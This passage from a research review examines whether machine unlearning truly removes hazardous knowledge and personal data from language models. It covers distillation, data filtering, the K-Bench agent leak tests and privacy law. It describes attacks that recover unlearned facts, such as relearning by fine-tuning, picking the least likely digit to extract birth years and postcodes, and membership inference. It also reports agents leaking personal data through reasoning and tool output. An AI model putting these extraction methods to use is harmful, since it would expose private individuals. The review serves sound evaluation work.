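Other researchers have stopped trying to repair the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that helps explain why. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both copies gave nearly the same outputs, but only the bilingual model still had Korean in its weights.

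Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues propose to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh model, which never receives the old weights and learns only from what the unlearned model still shows. This takes a lot of computation, so they also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise,

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

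and then repairs the damaged model by distillation. Here $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ makes the unlearning last better and the repair more expensive. In small tests on languages and arithmetic, UNDO at its strongest matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, more resistant to relearning, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They expect developers with more computing power to do better, but their experiments don't show this for a large model.

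Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of removal, since the model never learns most of the material. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with hazardous text and also fine-tuned them on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia fine-tuning didn't raise the models' scores on hazardous biology, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and caused no visible loss of general ability. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

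*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the filter's classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology texts, but that fewer than half of the texts it flags are hazardous. The paper's own method, which uses removable weights, is more robust to such labelling mistakes. In a model of 254 million weights, relearning biology took 92 million tokens after this method, 13 million after RMU, and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method made training on everything else about 6% less efficient.

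Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, undoing the best version of their filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, while undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as much. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size, so RMU may compare even worse in much larger models.

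In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go beyond filtering by using some of the removed documents during pretraining. At regular intervals, they train the model to get worse at predicting these documents, much as gradient difference does to a finished model. They then measure how much medical text the model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, the same model with RMU added needed 0.15 million, and theirs needed 2.09 million. That is about 20 times as much as with filtering alone, but 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, which an attacker with the weights could easily collect from published papers.

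## What the findings show about removing personal data

An attacker can reteach a model virology from published papers, but can't reteach it a person's birthday without already knowing the date. Privacy therefore depends less on how quickly a model relearns a fact than on whether the fact remains in the model after unlearning. The safety experiments suggest that it often does, but most of them tested expertise or well-known events, and it isn't clear that their results apply to one person's data.

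### Why a birthday might be easier to remove than a skill

Barez and colleagues call privacy the "most viable application" of unlearning. They argue that capabilities are harder to remove because a model can rebuild them from harmless pieces. For example, a model that has lost one method for making a dangerous chemical may work out another from the ordinary chemistry it has kept. Unlearning can also weaken the model's own safeguards, because much dangerous knowledge is useful to defenders. A model that has lost its knowledge of software flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them.

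None of this applies to a personal fact such as Dorota's birthday. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's, or from a birthday. Privacy researchers can also usually give the unlearning method the exact items to forget, which Li and colleagues did not assume they had.

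Hu and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that findings about knowledge also apply to private data. For example, earlier research had partly restored unlearned knowledge by storing a model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. When Hu and colleagues tried this on private data, it recovered little by itself.

Some personal data is easier to reconstruct than a birthday, though. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model someone's address and demographic details, then asks about that person's health. The model may infer the answer from what it has learned about similar people, even if its developer retrained it without that person's records. This recombination problem affects any attribute that can be predicted from other details.

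Barez and colleagues also have reservations about using unlearning for privacy. They describe legal frameworks as assuming that data is either deleted or not, but tests can only show that a fact is probably gone. Deletion requests also arrive one after another, and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. If every round removed 0.1% of a model's remaining ability, a thousand rounds would leave it with about 37% of its original ability. Developers could batch requests, but then people would have to wait for their data to be removed.

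### Invented people and famous ones

The main reason to expect the same failures when removing personal data is that researchers use the same methods, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU. Deeb and Roger also tested isolated facts, such as the years of historical events, and found recovery rates of at least 88% for those learned in pretraining. Applying this result to privacy is an inference, because they didn't test real people's data, but the year of an event is much more like a birth year than like expertise in virology.

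The model mostly did not recover the invented birthdays it had learned by fine-tuning. This is a problem for privacy research because its best-known benchmark, TOFU (2024), also uses invented facts learned by fine-tuning. TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model that never saw those authors. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the unlearning method NPO achieves statistically significant forgetting at all three sizes, but damages the rest of the model more as the forget set grows. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) notes that TOFU reuses its training questions in the test, which may inflate the scores.

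In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both pictures and text. They used identical settings to unlearn real faces that the models knew from pretraining and synthetic faces that they had added by fine-tuning. With NPO, performance on the synthetic faces collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The same happened with real and fictitious landmarks.

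Chew and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, making a model forget something it learned in pretraining must damage its other knowledge, and that their lower bound on the damage eventually grows with the square of how much the model has to forget. A developer can always undo fine-tuning without this damage by restoring the weights from before it, but no such earlier version exists for something learned in pretraining.

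The methods often failed on real people, landmarks and other concepts. RMU cut one model's accuracy from 88.8% to 2.5% on questions with a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% on text-only questions. NPO lowered accuracy by about 20 points both on the concepts the model was supposed to forget and on those it was supposed to keep. Unlearning may be harder in models that take images than in text-only models, because the same face can appear in countless different pictures.

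Other researchers have started to test unlearning on real people. *PULSE* (2025) uses celebrities that a model already recognises, and *PPU-Bench* (2026) tests whether particular facts about public figures can be removed while leaving the rest. But famous people are a poor stand-in for Dorota, who appears on one page. Hu and colleagues found no public dataset of real private information for testing unlearning, which they attribute largely to privacy law restricting the use and release of such data.

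Fine-tuning can also fail in the opposite way, when the model never properly memorises the personal details it is later meant to forget. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports this problem in prominent benchmarks for models that process images. An unlearning method tested on these benchmarks can get credit for removing details that were never in the weights.

### Choosing the least likely digit

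If tests on invented people make unlearning methods look better than they are, a failure on such a test should be taken seriously. Hu and colleagues found several such failures. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models until the models reproduced every answer exactly. They then used five methods to unlearn some of the details and tried to recover those details with full access to the model.

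The main attack exploits the fact that many unlearning methods make the correct answer unusually unlikely. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to finish "Dorota Wils was born in 196" with an 8. The model may now give 8 a probability of one in a billion and every other digit about one in a thousand. Its normal output is nonsense, but an attacker who knows that the next character must be a digit can pick the least likely one and get the right year.

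One of the methods trained the model to predict chosen postcodes badly while keeping its other predictions steady. When the researchers asked for the postcodes, the model produced gibberish and got a perfect score for forgetting. The attack then recovered about 97% of the postcodes' characters, though this test covered only five people. It recovered nothing comparable from a model that had never seen the records, so good guessing alone doesn't explain the result.

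Training the model to say "I don't know" hid the data even less. For years of birth, the error was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is the worst, but it fell to 0.03 when the researchers allowed only digits that could form a plausible year and took the most likely ones. NPO was more robust, as it had been in Łucki and colleagues' tests, but a search through many likely postcodes still came closer to the right one than the same number of random guesses.

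This also casts doubt on whether gradient difference removed the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment, where RTT failed to recover them. Hu and colleagues' attack recovered much of the private data, including years of birth, from models unlearned with gradient difference. The two groups used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other. But RTT can miss facts, so the birthdays may have been removed less thoroughly than they seemed.

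### Silence, absence and traces of membership

Most safety tests measure whether an attacker can get knowledge out of a model. For privacy, even the weakest kind of success, the model staying silent, is hard to check. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models working as agents that can search documents and look up records. They created 5,000 fictitious people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and tried to make the models forget 1,000 of them. They counted a leak if the information appeared anywhere in the agent's visible output, including its reasoning, its tool use and a summary requested afterwards.

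Before any unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B revealed the information in its final answer on 15% of questions, and in either the answer or the summary on 68%. A test that checks only the final answer would therefore miss most of these cases.

Yu and colleagues tried twenty published methods, and none demonstrably removed the information from the weights. Some left it easy to extract, and others broke the agent. One method, which they had to adapt, edits selected weights. It cut leaks about the people to be forgotten from 68% to 18%. But it also cut what the agent revealed about everyone else from 74% to 18%, so it had mostly made the model forget people in general.

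The approach that worked best on all three models detects questions about the protected people and replaces their names with noise before the model processes them, without changing the model's weights. On Llama, this reduced leaks from 68% to 0.3% and did not affect what the agent revealed about other people. However, Yu and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, and an attacker who adapts to the answers might do better. They also found that the best of the published methods varied by model.

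An agent can also leak data that was never in its weights. When Yu and colleagues put the information in the prompt or a searchable store instead, Llama revealed it on 22% to 86% of questions. One filter removed many dates of birth from the agent's answers, but the dates still appeared in its database lookup results, and the total leak rate didn't change.

How much these leaks matter depends on the attacker. Yu and colleagues only sent prompts and read text, so the leaks they found would affect even a model that stays on a company's servers. Hu and colleagues' attack needs the probabilities of very unlikely characters, which a provider can withhold. Once the weights are public, anyone can compute those probabilities or switch off a filter that hides Dorota's name. An attacker also needs less from a model in a privacy case than in a safety one, since a stalker needs only one address and someone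 planning a biological attack needs many correct answers that fit together.

Neither WMDP nor RTT tests for membership inference, the attack that could reveal who is on a clinic's patient list. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) frames this attack as a game. The attacker receives a model and a record, and must decide whether the developer trained the model on the record and then unlearned it, or never used the record. If unlearning is perfect, the attacker can do no better than guessing at random.

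Earlier evaluations had mostly applied the same rule to every record, such as treating anything the model predicts unusually well as a former training record. That works badly because some records are easy for any model to predict. Hayes and colleagues instead built a separate attack for each record, comparing models that had unlearned it with models that had never seen it to learn how they differ on that record. With this stronger attack, they found that earlier tests had substantially overestimated the privacy that unlearning provides, both in image classifiers and in a language model.

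Unlearning also protected some people while making other people's records easier to detect, including records that nobody had asked to remove. Two leading methods reduced privacy for more than half of the training records that were kept. One person's removal request could therefore expose someone else.

It is less clear how often this would happen with text from pretraining. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for studying memorisation, notes that it is generally difficult to detect whether a text was in a language model's pretraining data, and that most attacks do only slightly better than chance. Even before unlearning, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a model was trained on the choir's page. But Hayes and colleagues' main point, that a weak attack's failure is poor evidence of privacy, applies here too.

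### One page or thousands

Deeb and Roger's historical events also differ from Dorota's birthday in how often they appear online. Many web pages give the year Pac-Man came out, but only one gives her birthday. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequency affects unlearning. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which were shown ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the right answers, on questions about either the frequent or the rare people.

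In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography instead, it still did about 20 points better on the frequent people. Larger models kept even more of this knowledge while failing the questions. Models trained to reply "I don't know" could still complete at least 98% of the biographies.

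The pattern held for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. Krishnan and colleagues compared common facts, such as a country's capital or who wrote a book, with similar facts that appeared at least 100 times less often. The rare facts were easier to unlearn. With the common ones, the model sometimes stopped giving the right answer but could still recognise it as true almost as well as before.

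This is the best evidence that Dorota's case is easier than the safety results suggest. Deeb and Roger's 88% may be too high for a fact from a single page, though this is an inference, since they did not compare rare and common events. Benchmarks built on celebrities probably overstate how hard unlearning is for someone like her, while those built on fine-tuning understate it. The worst case for privacy is probably a leaked address that hundreds of websites have copied, because it is sensitive and also common enough to be hard to remove.

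*Hubble* could help settle the question. It inserted biographies and other texts into the pretraining data a controlled number of times, so researchers can compare how well unlearning works on rare and frequent data without relying on fine-tuning.

### What the law requires

Machine-learning researchers often assume that the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models as well as the data. Bogen and colleagues consider this unsettled, and they think it is extreme to demand that a company delete a whole model because of one request. The right also has exceptions for some research and other purposes.

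Their analysis suggests that what counts as success depends on the complaint. Suppose Dorota objects that the company used her data without permission. Stopping the model from revealing her birthday doesn't address this, and the closest remedy is to retrain the model without the choir's page. She might then have no complaint even if the model still inferred something about her from data that other people had agreed to share.

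If she objects to strangers finding out her birthday, suppression may be enough. In 2019 the EU's highest court considered what Google must do when someone asks it to remove search results about them. Google had to hide the links from users in the EU, but not necessarily delete the information from its underlying storage. Its measures had to prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge suppression in AI models similarly, by asking whether the company made a reasonable effort and how hard it is to extract the information afterwards.

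So Barez and colleagues' contrast between a binary law and probabilistic tests doesn't hold everywhere. A court that asks how difficult extraction is can use evidence like K-Bench's. Under that standard, a company that hosts its own model might satisfy Dorota's request by replacing her name with noise, even though the date would stay in the weights. If the law requires the date to be gone from the weights, no method in K-Bench has been shown to remove it, and retraining is the only safe option. Retraining may also take too long, since California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

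Even retraining a model without someone's data depends on finding that data. Barez and colleagues' case for privacy rests on the data being identifiable, but Bogen and colleagues point out that training sets aren't organised by person. If someone asks a company to remove pictures of them, it has to decide whether to include family photographs and pictures in which they appear in the background. Software that searches for such material makes mistakes. Suppression has a different drawback, because a company may have to keep a record of a person's birthday in order to block it.
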